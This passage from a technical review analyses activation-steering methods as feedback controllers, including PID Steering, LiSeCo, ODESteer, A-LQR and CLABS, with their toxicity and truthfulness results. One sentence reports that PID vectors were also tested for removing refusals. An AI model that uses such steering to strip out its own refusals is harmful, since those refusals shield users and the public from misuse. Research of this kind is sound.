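A thermostat can run for days, so the temperature has time to settle, but a controller that acts across a model's layers has only 26 steps in Gemma 2 2B and 32 in Llama 3 8B. In the worked example, with an integral term in the controller, the error first returns to zero at layer 10 and comes within 0.01 of zero at layer 20. If the model had ended at layer 5, the error would have been −0.35, compared with 0.51 for the proportional controller. That error is smaller, but the activations would have overshot the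 target instead of falling short.

The layers of a trained model also do different jobs, so there is no particular reason to expect A and w to settle. In a real model, "steady-state error" can mean little more than an error that keeps the same direction over many layers. Nguyen and colleagues accept part of this point, noting that depth is finite and that nobody knows at which layer the error will settle. They recommend a gain that reduces the error quickly, with a derivative term to limit the overshoot.

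Two plots support the theory, one from a network with 150 layers and random weights and the other from Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct. In the random network, the curve levels off above zero with the proportional controller alone. Adding the integral term brings it to zero after a large overshoot, and adding the derivative term makes the overshoot much smaller. This is good evidence that the mechanism works as designed, but a random network is an easy case because all of its layers come from the same distribution and it has several times as many layers as Qwen.

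The plots show the dot product between the error at each layer and the initial error. This is a reasonable measure of how much of the original error remains, but it can be zero even when there is still an error, because the remaining error could be orthogonal to the initial one.

The error also depends on whether one measures it before or after the push. With Kp = 1, the push places the average exactly on the target at every layer, and the next layer adds back the leftover error of 0.3 in the worked example. With an integral term, the average reaches each layer on target, and the push then moves it 0.375 past the target so that it will be on target again one layer later. Mean-AcT at full strength therefore has no average error just after each push, although it has a steady-state error in Nguyen and colleagues' sense.

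### Results on toxicity

The main test used 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and averaged the results over ten runs. Nguyen and colleagues built PID steering by adding integral and derivative terms to sequential Mean-AcT, so comparing the two methods tests the effect of those terms. In the table, the classifier is based on RoBERTa, the judge is Llama 3 8B Instruct, and Mistral 7B scores the output's perplexity.

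| Model and method | Toxic, classifier (%) | Toxic, judge (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity of output | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 2B**, unsteered | 4.17 ± 0.32 | 13.42 ± 1.08 | 13.98 | 6.68 | 53.1 |
| Mean-AcT, non-sequential | 1.12 ± 0.23 | 5.20 ± 0.42 | 14.53 | 6.81 | 51.7 |
| Mean-AcT, sequential | 0.68 ± 0.21 | 3.23 ± 0.44 | 14.92 | 6.97 | 51.8 |
| PID, sequential | 0.51 ± 0.21 | 2.90 ± 0.55 | 15.22 | 7.02 | 51.3 |
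| **Llama 3 8B**, unsteered | 5.80 | 15.00 | 9.06 | 5.68 | 65.3 |
| Mean-AcT, non-sequential | 1.78 ± 0.33 | 6.56 ± 0.54 | 9.36 | 5.45 | 64.4 |
| Mean-AcT, sequential | 1.21 ± 0.41 | 5.09 ± 0.64 | 9.83 | 5.71 | 64.2 |
| PID, sequential | 0.72 ± 0.49 | 4.36 ± 0.81 | 9.56 | 6.08 | 64.5 |

PID has the lowest toxicity on both models. Measured by the classifier, it reduces toxicity by up to 8.2 times on Gemma and 8.1 times on Llama. Measured by the judge, the reductions are about 4.6 and 3.4 times. Nguyen and colleagues incorrectly report the larger figures for both kinds of scorer.

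Most of the improvement over fixed vectors comes from measuring the error sequentially. On Gemma, switching from non-sequential to sequential Mean-AcT lowers the classifier's figure by 0.44 points, and adding the extra PID terms lowers it by another 0.17. The judge's figure falls by 1.97 and then by 0.33. The PID terms contribute more on Llama, where the switch to sequential lowers the classifier's figure by 0.57 points and the PID terms lower it by another 0.49. The judge's figure there falls by 1.47 and then by 0.73.

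The difference between PID and sequential Mean-AcT is small enough that chance could explain some of it. On Gemma, the classifier flagged about 7 continuations per 1,000 prompts with Mean-AcT and 5 with PID, and the intervals overlap (4.7 to 8.9 for Mean-AcT, 3.0 to 7.2 for PID). The intervals also overlap on Llama (8.0 to 16.2 for Mean-AcT, 2.3 to 12.1 for PID).

Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. If the ± figures are standard deviations over ten independent runs, the gap is about 1.8 standard errors on Gemma and 2.4 on Llama, where 2 is the usual rough threshold. A further judge, QVQ-72B-Preview, also gave PID lower toxicity scores: 3.40% against 3.70% on Gemma and 4.90% against 5.73% on Llama, with no overlap between the intervals. PID probably reduces toxicity slightly more than sequential Mean-AcT in this setup, although Skifstad and colleagues found the opposite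 on Gemma when they ran both methods themselves.

The side effects are also similar. On Gemma, PID has slightly higher perplexity than sequential Mean-AcT, both on Wikipedia and on the model's own output, and a slightly lower MMLU score. On Llama, PID has lower perplexity on Wikipedia but higher perplexity on the model's own output, and its MMLU score is 0.3 points higher. Nearly all of these differences are within the reported ranges.

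The choice of scorer can matter more than the choice of controller. On Gemma, the classifier rated 0.74% of continuations toxic under a version of Inference-Time Intervention, close to the rate for sequential Mean-AcT, and the model kept more of its MMLU score (52.6). But the judge rated 5.36% of the continuations toxic, compared with 3.23% for sequential Mean-AcT.

PID's results on Gemma might also have a simpler explanation, which is that it pushes harder, since an integral term adds to the push as long as the errors keep the same sign. In the worked example, the settled push is 0.375 with the integral term and 0.25 without it. If this explains the results, Mean-AcT at a slightly higher strength might reach the same toxicity with the same side effects. The table has only one row for each version of each method, which isn't enough to test this.

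Nguyen and colleagues used PID and Mean-AcT to give pictures from the image generator FLUX.1 Schnell a cyberpunk or steampunk style, and scored the results on 512 prompts. At strengths between 0.4 and 0.8, PID produced a stronger style than Mean-AcT and kept slightly less of the original content. This would be expected if PID gave a larger push at the same nominal strength. In their tests of removing refusals, PID vectors scored somewhat higher than ordinary difference-in-means vectors.

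### Effect of the gains

Nguyen and colleagues also varied the three gains. On Gemma 2 2B, toxicity fell sharply as Ki rose from 0 to 0.05 and then levelled off. When Ki was high and Kp was low, performance became erratic, and a small derivative term helped prevent this. Changing Kp altered the size of the effect but left the overall pattern much the same. They found a similar pattern on another model and task, which suggests that the gains don't need a completely new search for each model and task.

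As in the theory, a high integral gain causes trouble when there is little proportional action, and the derivative term acts as a damper in a real model, even though it did little in the worked example.

It is weaker evidence that the improvement comes from memory of past errors. The gain of 0.05 multiplies a sum of the errors from every earlier layer, so the integral term can grow large even though the gain is small compared with Kp = 1. If the error stayed about the same size for 20 layers, the integral term would reach 0.05 × 20 = 1 times the error, as large as the proportional term with Kp = 1. Successful steering shrinks the error, so the real figure would be lower. Raising Ki therefore adds both memory and total steering strength. To separate them, one could replace the integral term at each layer with a vector of the same length that points along the current error. If toxicity fell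 just as far, memory would have contributed nothing beyond the added strength.

### Is it feedback at run time?

Skifstad and colleagues call PID Steering effectively open-loop because its vectors are fixed before a user types anything. This is consistent with how Nguyen and colleagues describe the method. They call it a "drop-in replacement for the steering vector computation step", and their stability proofs concern the average error over pairs of training examples.

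PID steering does use feedback during calibration, and the toxicity table suggests that this helps. The steering vectors are then fixed before the model is used.

The worked example shows what difference this makes to a user. Suppose that three prompts have the same layer factor of 0.8 but disturbances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The calibration average is 0.3. These are the errors at which each prompt would settle:

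| Controller | Disturbance 0.2 | Disturbance 0.3 | Disturbance 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, vectors fixed in advance | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| With integral term, vectors fixed in advance | −0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Proportional, measured live | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| With integral term, measured live | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the vectors are fixed, adding the integral term lowers all three errors by 0.5 but leaves the differences between them unchanged. Fixed vectors add the same push to each prompt's error and to the average error, so the push cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and how far a prompt lies from the average can't change. Live measurement narrows these differences, even with proportional control alone.

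The stability result has the same limit. Suppose each layer multiplies errors by 1.1 instead of 0.8. With Kp = 0.5 and Ki = 0.25, the calibration average still settles at zero. But a prompt that starts slightly off the average moves 10% further away at each layer and ends up about 12 times as far away after 26 layers. The controller can't correct this because it never measures that prompt.

Fixing the vectors in advance also means that badly chosen gains would show up during calibration, before anyone uses the model. A controller that measures live activations can respond to an unusual prompt, but it also has to stay stable on that prompt. Skifstad and colleagues built such a live PID controller as one of their baselines.

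PID vectors could also serve as the directions for ablation at several layers. Ablation would then provide feedback at run time, but it would also do so with ordinary difference-in-means vectors.

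## Feedback on activations measured while the model runs

Since 2024, researchers have built several controllers that, unlike PID Steering, measure activations while the model processes the user's prompt. They differ in what they measure, how often, and whether they account for how the model's later computation will change the effect of an adjustment. The most elaborate is Activation-LQR (A-LQR), which plans its adjustments across all layers in advance and scales them by a measurement taken during the run. Three other methods illustrate the problems it tries to solve.

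### Steering by predicted reward

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, treat a model generating text as a system whose state changes with every token. Their method, RE-Control, uses a separate network, called a value function, to estimate from the current activation the reward the finished answer will receive. They train this network with the Bellman equation, which makes the value of a state match the expected value of the states that follow.

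*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) describes where the push goes. RE-Control adds it to the last activation z before the model computes token probabilities:

probabilities = softmax(W(z + u) + b)

Here W and b are parameters of the model's final layer, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The method finds u by gradient ascent, taking small steps in the direction that raises the estimated value fastest. The model then picks a token, and RE-Control measures the next activation. The feedback loop therefore includes the generated text, with one measurement per token.

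RE-Control looks ahead by using a value function to estimate how the answer will turn out. But learning that estimate takes a lot of data (Kong and colleagues used 349,000 prompts), and the method has no setpoint to mark when it has steered enough. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) also objects that RE-Control learns from scores for single answers, although alignment data usually consists of preferences between two answers. It adds a training term that keeps the value of the edited activation close to that of a preferred answer, which is meant to stop the controller from raising the estimate without improving the text.

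### Keeping activations within a range

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, use a simpler sensor. They train a linear probe at each layer to predict a score for the text, such as the probability that it is toxic. The user sets a minimum and maximum score. LiSeCo changes the activation only when the probe's score falls outside this range, making the smallest change along the probe's weights that brings the score back to the nearest limit. It acts at every layer after the eighth, so its feedback loop runs across layers, as in activation capping.

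Cheng and Amo Alonso first set out to find the smallest total push that keeps all the layers in range. For example, a push at layer 10 might make one at layer 11 unnecessary. Solving this exactly would require a calculation through the whole network on every forward pass, so they solved each layer separately. LiSeCo therefore bases each push on the current layer and doesn't account for its effect on later layers.

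The method guarantees by construction that the probe's score will lie within the range after each push, as activation capping does for its own projection. The method's guarantee doesn't cover the generated text. Tightening the limit steadily reduced the share of toxic or negative continuations, but even extreme limits didn't eliminate them.

The gap was widest on unfamiliar text. Cheng and Amo Alonso steered models to continue English prompts in Spanish, and a classifier estimated the probability that the output was Spanish. For Gemma 2 2B, the average was 0.91 on text like the training data, 0.82 on poems, 0.61 on parliamentary debates and 0.29 on code. Gemma often produced French or Portuguese instead. The probe was trained only to distinguish Spanish from English, so it may have classified other Romance languages as Spanish. For Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, no average was below 0.88.

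### Several small steps at one layer

A fixed vector moves an activation in a straight line. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ODESteer*, criticise this reliance on a single step. As *Understanding the Theoretical Foundations of Deep Neural Networks through Differential Equations* (2026) explains, their framework treats activation addition as one step in the numerical solution of an ordinary differential equation (ODE):

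da/dt = v(a)

The steering direction v(a) can depend on the current activation a. ODESteer takes several steps and recomputes the direction at each one using barrier functions, which are used in control theory to keep a system inside a safe region.

A two-dimensional example shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose an activation at (1, 0) should move along a circle around the origin. One step of length 1 at right angles to the radius ends at (1, 1), 41% too far from the centre. Ten steps, each a tenth of the current radius and at right angles to it, end only about 5% too far out.

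The transformer doesn't run between these inner steps. Each step starts from the result of the last, which resembles feedback, but the final push is still a function of the activation that ODESteer first read. The steps calculate a curved path for the push and don't measure its effect on the model. Any real feedback has to come from later layers or later tokens.

*ODESteer* reports a 5.7% improvement over the best earlier steering methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and a 2.4% improvement on RealToxicityPrompts.

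### How A-LQR plans its pushes

LiSeCo avoids planning because the layers are too complicated to solve exactly. A-LQR (Skifstad et al., ICML 2026) replaces each layer with a linear approximation, so the problem can be solved with the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method from the 1960s.

Four steps take place offline:

1. Compute the difference in means at each layer, and split it into a length μ and a direction v.
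2. Compute each layer's *Jacobian*, A, at the average activation of the desired examples. The Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how much each output entry changes when each input entry changes slightly. A small change δ in the layer's input then changes its output by about Aδ.
3. Choose a penalty Q on the error at each layer, a penalty R on the size of each push, and a separate penalty on the error at the end.
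4. Find the gains K that make the total penalty as small as possible.

The last step uses the *Riccati recursion*, which works backwards from the final layer. With single numbers in place of matrices, it is

K = AS' / (S' + R)

S = A²S'R / (S' + R) + Q

where S' is the future cost of one unit of squared error at the next layer, and S is the same cost one layer earlier. The recursion starts by setting S' to the penalty on the final error. These are the gains for four pushes when both error penalties are 1:

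| Layer factor A | Push penalty R | First push | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Early pushes are larger because they reduce the error at every later layer, while the last push reduces it at only one. A higher penalty on pushing lowers all the gains. In the bottom row, each layer halves the error without steering, so the controller pushes less. An ordinary proportional controller doesn't make these adjustments unless someone tunes its gain layer by layer.

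When the model runs, A-LQR reads the projection v·z of the activation z entering each layer. It then adds this push to the layer's output:

u = (β* − v·z)Kv

The setpoint is β* = λμ, where the user chooses the strength λ. Everything in the formula except v·z is fixed before the run, so the method measures only one number per layer during the run. A-LQR steers only the last token's activation and repeats the procedure for each new token. Steering every token gave only marginal gains on toxicity and truthfulness, and it harmed fluency.

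Since K and v are both fixed, the push at a given layer always lies along the same vector, Kv, and the error determines only the push's length and sign. The minimal-push formula works the same way, except that it pushes along v and closes the whole gap at once. A-LQR pushes along Kv rather than v because the layer turns an error along v into an error along Av, and the push has to act on that new error.

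### What the setpoint means

The strength λ is less intuitive than it looks because the setpoint λμ is measured from zero. Suppose undesired examples have an average projection of 4 and desired ones an average of 10, so their difference μ is 6. Setting λ = 1 puts the setpoint at 6, which is closer to the undesired average, while λ = 2 puts it at 12, above the desired average.

Even so, raising λ strengthens the steering effect. Skifstad and colleagues had models continue "Once upon a time" while steering towards football and church at the same time, with a separate error for each. As λ rose from 0.5 to 2.5, the share of continuations about football rose from 14% to 90%, and the share about church from 2% to 62%. Both concepts had the same λ throughout, so a given λ doesn't affect every concept equally.

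A-LQR also tends to stop short of its setpoint because it has no integral term and penalizes stronger steering. If every layer in the first row of the gain table added 0.3 to the error, a controller with a gain of 0.62 would settle at an error of about 0.49. According to the argument for PID Steering, this remaining error should be a weakness.

### Are the layers close enough to linear?

A layer's Jacobian changes with the activation, but A-LQR computes it at only one point. If the Jacobians at other points were very different, the precomputed gains would be wrong for most prompts.

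Skifstad and colleagues therefore sampled 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared them in pairs, using a score from 0 to 1 that measures how well the dominant output directions of two Jacobians align. For arbitrary prompts, the score was about 0.8 in early and late layers but lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, clouds, the score in the middle layers was around 0.5. Other models showed a similar pattern.

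This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the score ignores which inputs produce those outputs. Suppose one layer copies the first entry of its input to the first entry of its output, and another copies the second entry of its input to the same place. Their Jacobians would score a perfect 1, even though the layers depend on different input entries. The middle layers are also where Cheng and Amo Alonso found toxicity and sentiment easiest to read, so the approximation is least certain in a region that matters for steering.

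A more direct test is to run a controller and see how far the activations stray. Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on this distance. For single numbers, the largest possible distance d' at the next layer is

d' = cd + ε + (L/2)d²

where d is the distance now, c is the fraction that remains after the controller acts, ε is the mismatch in the reference path, and L measures how curved the layer is. With c = 0.4, ε = 0.1 and L = 0.2, a starting distance of 1 shrinks to 0.6, 0.38 and 0.26, and settles near 0.17. A starting distance of 10 gives 14.1 at the next layer and keeps growing. The bound is then useless, although the real activations may still behave well.

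In ten test runs on Gemma, the measured error stayed below the bound at every layer. With unusual inputs, such as a Japanese prompt tracking a reference path from code, the bound became looser but the tracking remained stable. However, Skifstad and colleagues estimated L from the largest value in a sample, so a more strongly curved region could break the bound. The theorem also covers a controller that corrects the whole difference between the activation and a reference, whereas A-LQR as used corrects only the part along v. Like LiSeCo's guarantee, this one concerns activations, so the text can still be toxic when the tracking is perfect.

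### Results on toxicity

Skifstad and colleagues also built Setpoint-PID (S-PID) to separate the effect of planning from that of live measurement. S-PID uses the same live error as A-LQR but feeds it to an ordinary PID controller. In the table, PID-AcT is their re-run of PID Steering, and ActAdd is Activation Addition. Each toxicity rate comes from 5,000 continuations.

| Model and method | When it measures | Toxic (%) | MMLU | Perplexity of output |
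|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 2B**, unsteered | | 4.16 | 54.5 | 8.95 |
| ActAdd | offline | 1.10 | 35.8 | 11.42 |
| Mean-AcT | offline | 0.50 | 54.6 | 8.70 |
| PID-AcT | offline | 0.86 | 54.0 | 8.20 |
| ODESteer | live | 0.58 | 52.5 | 11.62 |
| S-PID | live | 0.80 | 53.2 | 11.68 |
| A-LQR | live | 0.18 | 53.6 | 12.26 |
| **Llama 3 8B**, unsteered | | 5.14 | 66.0 | 6.74 |
| ActAdd | offline | 0.56 | 47.8 | 12.56 |
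| Mean-AcT | offline | 0.72 | 66.1 | 7.92 |
| PID-AcT | offline | 0.70 | 66.8 | 7.59 |
| ODESteer | live | 0.70 | 58.6 | 8.72 |
| S-PID | live | 0.66 | 65.8 | 8.10 |
| A-LQR | live | 0.12 | 67.1 | 8.35 |
| **Qwen 2.5 14B**, unsteered | | 3.26 | 79.4 | 8.30 |
| ActAdd | offline | 0.16 | 61.2 | 10.81 |
| Mean-AcT | offline | 3.64 | 78.5 | 10.03 |
| PID-AcT | offline | 3.52 | 78.5 | 8.99 |
| ODESteer | live | 0.68 | 79.7 | 10.82 |
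| S-PID | live | 0.60 | 78.6 | 8.17 |
| A-LQR | live | 0.12 | 78.5 | 9.01 |

A-LQR had the lowest toxicity on all three models. On Gemma, it produced about 9 toxic continuations, compared with 25 for Mean-AcT, and the difference is probably not due to chance. But it raised perplexity by 37%, while Mean-AcT lowered it slightly. Someone who cares about fluency could reasonably prefer the fixed vectors.

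The Qwen results are stronger evidence for A-LQR. ActAdd's fixed vector suppressed toxicity about as well as A-LQR did, with about 8 toxic continuations compared with about 6. But at the chosen strength, ActAdd lowered the model's MMLU score by 18 points, while A-LQR lowered it by less than 1.

Measuring activations live doesn't seem to be enough by itself. S-PID is barely better than PID-AcT on Gemma and Llama, even though PID-AcT doesn't use the user's prompt. The gap between S-PID and A-LQR is larger, and the presence of feedback can't explain it because both use the same live signal.

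The re-runs also weaken the case for PID Steering. On Llama, PID-AcT's rate of 0.70% is close to the 0.72% that Nguyen and colleagues published, but Mean-AcT did much better than in their table and matched PID-AcT. On Qwen 2.5 14B, neither method improved on the unsteered model.

That last result may reflect the tuning more than the methods. Skifstad and colleagues tuned all the baselines themselves, and researchers have less incentive to find the best settings for a rival method than for their own. They write in the text that they tuned for toxicity and distinct-n and left perplexity as a blind check, but in the table's caption they write that they kept perplexity within an acceptable margin. On Qwen 2.5 3B, S-PID has a perplexity of 376, compared with 9 for the unsteered model, so they can't have applied any sensible margin to that row.

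### The same signal with two controllers

A further experiment compares S-PID and A-LQR at several strengths, using only highly toxic prompts. A sharp fall in distinct-2 indicates repetition.

| λ | Gemma 2 2B, S-PID: toxic (%) / distinct-2 | Gemma 2 2B, A-LQR | Llama 3 8B, S-PID | Llama 3 8B, A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 33.2 / 0.62 | 33.2 / 0.62 | 39.7 / 0.69 | 39.7 / 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 13.9 / 0.68 | 19.2 / 0.63 | 15.0 / 0.72 | 19.2 / 0.62 |
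| 1 | 4.5 / 0.66 | 12.4 / 0.62 | 2.7 / 0.54 | 13.2 / 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 / 0.58 | 6.9 / 0.63 | 0.7 / 0.27 | 7.6 / 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.0 / 0.26 | 2.4 / 0.62 | 0.3 / 0.19 | 3.7 / 0.58 |
| 2.5 | not tested | 1.0 / 0.56 | not tested | 1.3 / 0.55 |

At equal λ, S-PID always reduces toxicity more than A-LQR. Skifstad and colleagues suggest that a simple controller can reach moderate setpoints without harming the text, so planning helps only at extreme ones. Another possible explanation is that S-PID gets closer to its setpoint, because its integral term keeps correcting until the error is gone, while A-LQR stops short. The same λ would then mean weaker steering under A-LQR.

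Comparing settings that give similar toxicity is fairer. On Llama, A-LQR at λ = 2.5 has lower toxicity than S-PID at λ = 1 (1.3% against 2.7%) and slightly less repetition. On Gemma, S-PID at λ = 1.5 beats A-LQR at λ = 2.5 on both measures. S-PID also does better on the larger Gemma 2 9B, while A-LQR does better on Qwen 2.5 14B. The advantage of planning therefore depends on the model. Perplexity could change these rankings, since incoherent text can have a high distinct-2, but perplexity isn't reported for this experiment.

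### Truthfulness and its cost

Skifstad and colleagues also steered models towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA. The score is the percentage of answers judged true multiplied by the percentage judged informative, so a model can't score well by giving evasive answers.

| Model | Unsteered: score / MMLU | ODESteer | S-PID | A-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.6 / 51.9 | 63.5 / 52.9 | 58.3 / 50.8 | 67.8 / 48.8 |
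| Llama 3 8B | 46.2 / 64.7 | 62.4 / 59.6 | 63.0 / 64.4 | 63.6 / 65.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 53.2 / 78.8 | 71.6 / 78.1 | 61.5 / 75.9 | 76.3 / 71.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 55.3 / 82.8 | not tested | 78.5 / 79.2 | 84.7 / 75.4 |

The truthfulness gains are large, especially on the biggest model, where A-LQR raised the score by 29 points. But that model's MMLU score fell from 82.8 to 75.4. On Qwen 2.5 14B, A-LQR scored about 5 points higher than ODESteer on truthfulness and 6 points lower on MMLU. It's odd for a model to become more truthful while answering fewer factual questions correctly. The steering direction may capture a cautious style that suits TruthfulQA's trick questions, or the steering may be too strong. The penalties Q and R came from the toxicity experiments, so tuning them for this task might reduce the drop in MMLU.

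The absolute scores are probably too high for every method, because the steering data came from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and the test came from the open-ended version, which asks the same questions. Skifstad and colleagues don't describe holding out any questions for the test.

The published results for PID-AcT on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B are identical for all three truthfulness measures, down to the second decimal of the reported spread. The same is true of Linear-AcT, a relative of Mean-AcT. For each method, at least one model's figures are almost certainly a copying error, so these rows can't show how much live measurement adds over offline methods.

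### Speed and memory

On one graphics card, Llama 3 8B generated 47.3 tokens per second without steering, 47.6 with ActAdd, 40.6 with ODESteer, 34.5 with S-PID and 33.9 with A-LQR. A-LQR slowed the model by 28%. It slowed Qwen 2.5 14B by 32%, which added about 1.5 seconds for every 100 tokens.

A-LQR also stores a gain matrix K for each layer. These matrices take 2.0 GB for Llama 3 8B, whose weights take 9.6 GB, and 6.2 GB for Qwen 2.5 32B. But the formula uses K only in the product Kv, which is fixed for a given behaviour. Storing Kv instead would take less than a megabyte for the Llama model. This might not save much time, since S-PID has no gain matrices and is almost as slow as A-LQR.

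The offline stage's memory use is harder to reduce. For Qwen 2.5 14B, computing full Jacobians directly used 13 GB of memory beyond the model itself, while a slower method that builds them piece by piece used 4 GB. The Jacobians have to be computed once per model and reference path, not once per prompt.

*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) extends the approach to models that control robots. These models refine each planned movement over several passes, so the controller, WA-LQR, runs through all the layers on every pass. The tests varied the camera angle, the gripper's starting position or the amount of noise in the image. Steering raised success rates by up to 41% where activations for the relevant feature were linearly separable. WA-LQR improved robustness further and helped avoid excessive steering in settings where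 ActAdd was less reliable.

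## Feedback along the generated text

A controller that works along the generated text gets one step per token to correct an error, and it can read the same layer every time. The error then measures how far the text is from the intended behaviour at each point. Controllers that work across layers, such as A-LQR, have only a few dozen steps, each at a different layer.

Suppose someone steers a model towards writing cheerful letters. The word "unfortunately" in a happy sentence may lower the projection for a token or two before it recovers on its own. If the letter turns to a relative's illness, the projection stays low, and each gloomy sentence makes another more likely. The projection at a single token can be the same in both cases, so a rule without memory applies the same correction to both, although the second needs more.

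Steered text doesn't always drift. *VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models by adding a vector at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer. On 120 maths questions, with up to 6,144 tokens per answer, the effect of steering did not fade. The researchers also ran each finished answer through the model with and without the vectors. The vectors changed the model's internal states at later tokens very little, so steering here probably affected later text mainly through the words it changed. But *VERS* steered only 3% to 5% of tokens, and steering every token could have a different effect.

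Steering strength can follow a schedule over time. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) starts with strong steering and weakens it as the answer grows, to reduce the repetition that constant steering causes. Zhu and Zhu describe linear and exponential versions. These schedules are open-loop, because changing the steering strength by hand at one step would not change it at later steps. If the goal is a cheerful tone, for example, the steering weakens at the same rate whether or not the text is still cheerful.

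### Choosing which tokens to steer

Eshraghi and colleagues describe two gates, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP) and Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS). Both have a steering budget, such as half of all tokens.

Eshraghi and colleagues build the steering vector from a sparse autoencoder. They find the ten features that differ most on average between texts with the behaviour and neutral texts, add their directions, and scale the sum to length 1. Let u be this direction, reversed if the aim is to suppress the behaviour, so that a higher projection u·x always means the token is closer to what the user wants.

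CFP steers a token if

u·x ≤ τ

where τ is a threshold. It therefore steers the least aligned tokens and leaves the others alone. Eshraghi and colleagues adjust τ on separate prompts until the gate uses its budget. They do this with steering switched on, because each push tends to improve later readings. A threshold set on unsteered text would select too few tokens once steering began.

CLABS first converts the projection to a standard score ŝ, the number of standard deviations above or below its average on the calibration prompts. With a setpoint s*, the error at token t is e(t) = s* − ŝ(t). CLABS keeps a leaky average of past errors, in which older errors count for less and less:

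ē(t) = (1 − β)ē(t−1) + βe(t)

It then calculates a steering probability:

p(t) = p₀ + κp e(t) + κi ē(t)

CLABS clips the result to between 0 and 1, then steers the token with that probability. Eshraghi and colleagues adjust p₀ to meet the budget.

Here are the steering probabilities for a brief dip and a longer drift, with p₀ = 0.3, κp = 0.2, κi = 0.6 and β = 0.2:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
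|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dip: error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dip: steering probability | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Drift: error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drift: steering probability | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

At the third token, the current error is 1 in both cases, so CFP would make the same decision. CLABS steers with probability 0.62 after the dip and 0.79 after the drift. A drawback of the memory is that CLABS remains more likely to steer for several tokens after the text has recovered.

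The experiments use κp = 1 and κi = 0.2, which gives past errors much less weight than in the example. With these gains, past errors would change the example's probability at the third token by at most 0.06, instead of 0.17. With β = 0.2, the average covers roughly the last five tokens, so it can show that a drift has lasted for a phrase, but not whether it has lasted for several paragraphs.

### What the stability theorem assumes

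Steering changes the text, and the text changes later readings. A gate that overreacts could therefore alternate between steering too much and too little. To find out which gains avoid this, Eshraghi and colleagues assume a linear response:

ŝ(t+1) = φŝ(t) + (1 − φ)b + g m(t) + noise

Here φ is how much of one token's alignment carries over to the next, b is the usual level without steering, and g is how much steering a token raises the next reading. The value of m(t) is 1 if CLABS steers the token and 0 if it doesn't. If p(t) stays strictly between 0 and 1, the average error is certain to settle when

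0 ≤ φ − gκp < 1

0 ≤ gκi < (2 − β)(1 + φ − gκp) / β

The first condition prevents the response to the current error from overshooting at the next token. The second limits the memory term. With the gains used in the experiments, the second condition holds easily whenever the first does. The first requires g to be no larger than φ, but Eshraghi and colleagues don't report estimates of φ or g for either model, so it isn't clear whether their settings satisfy it.

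The assumption of a constant g is also doubtful, because a push affects the next reading only through the token the model writes. In the main tests, the sampling temperature was 0.1, so the model nearly always chose its most likely token. Many pushes therefore probably made no difference to the next reading, while a few changed it a lot.

The probability is also unlikely to stay strictly between 0 and 1. With κp = 1, a change of about one standard deviation in the reading moves it from 0 to 1. If the readings follow a normal distribution with the same spread as in calibration, at most about 38% of tokens can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. For the others, CLABS either always steers or never does, much like CFP.

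Even if the condition doesn't hold, the readings in this linear model can swing back and forth but can't grow without limit, because each push has a limited size and its effect fades.

The theory also shows why CLABS doesn't reach its setpoint exactly. Unlike the sum of past errors in PID Steering, a leaky average forgets. If the error stayed at zero, the average would fall to zero too, and the steering probability would return to p₀, which was too low to reach the setpoint in the first place. Some error has to remain to keep the probability higher. The settled error is

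e = ((1 − φ)(s* − b) − gp₀) / (1 − φ + g(κp + κi))

For example, let φ = 0.6, g = 0.4, b = 0 and s* = 0.75, with p₀ and the gains from the table. The error settles at 0.25, whereas it would settle at 0.375 if κi were zero.

The fraction of tokens steered, q, matters more than the leak. In the linear model, the average reading settles at b + gq/(1 − φ). CLABS steers half of the tokens in this example and reaches an average of 0.5, but steering a random half would give the same average. The linear model therefore can't explain why choosing tokens well would produce a stronger effect. Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude from their experiments that some tokens respond to steering more than others.

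### Results at equal budgets

The experiments used two base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which were not trained to follow instructions. The three targets were less toxicity, more fear and more sadness. All the gates used the same vector and strength, and the fraction of tokens they steered stayed within 0.04 of the budget.

The main control is a gate that steers tokens at random. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) introduced this method in *A Coin Flip Per Token*. In Llama, steering a random half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering every token. For fear and sadness, achieving over 75% of the full effect required steering about 70% of the tokens. The best steering strength increased as the fraction of steered tokens fell. The tests of CFP and CLABS used the same strength at every budget, which may have made all the gates less effective at small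 budgets.

CFP and CLABS changed the behaviour more than the other gates for every combination of model and target. At the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of random gating or of gates that steer where the model is uncertain about the next token. CLABS led most clearly at these budgets, and the gates differed less as the budget grew. When it steered about half of the tokens, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the full effect on fear and sadness.

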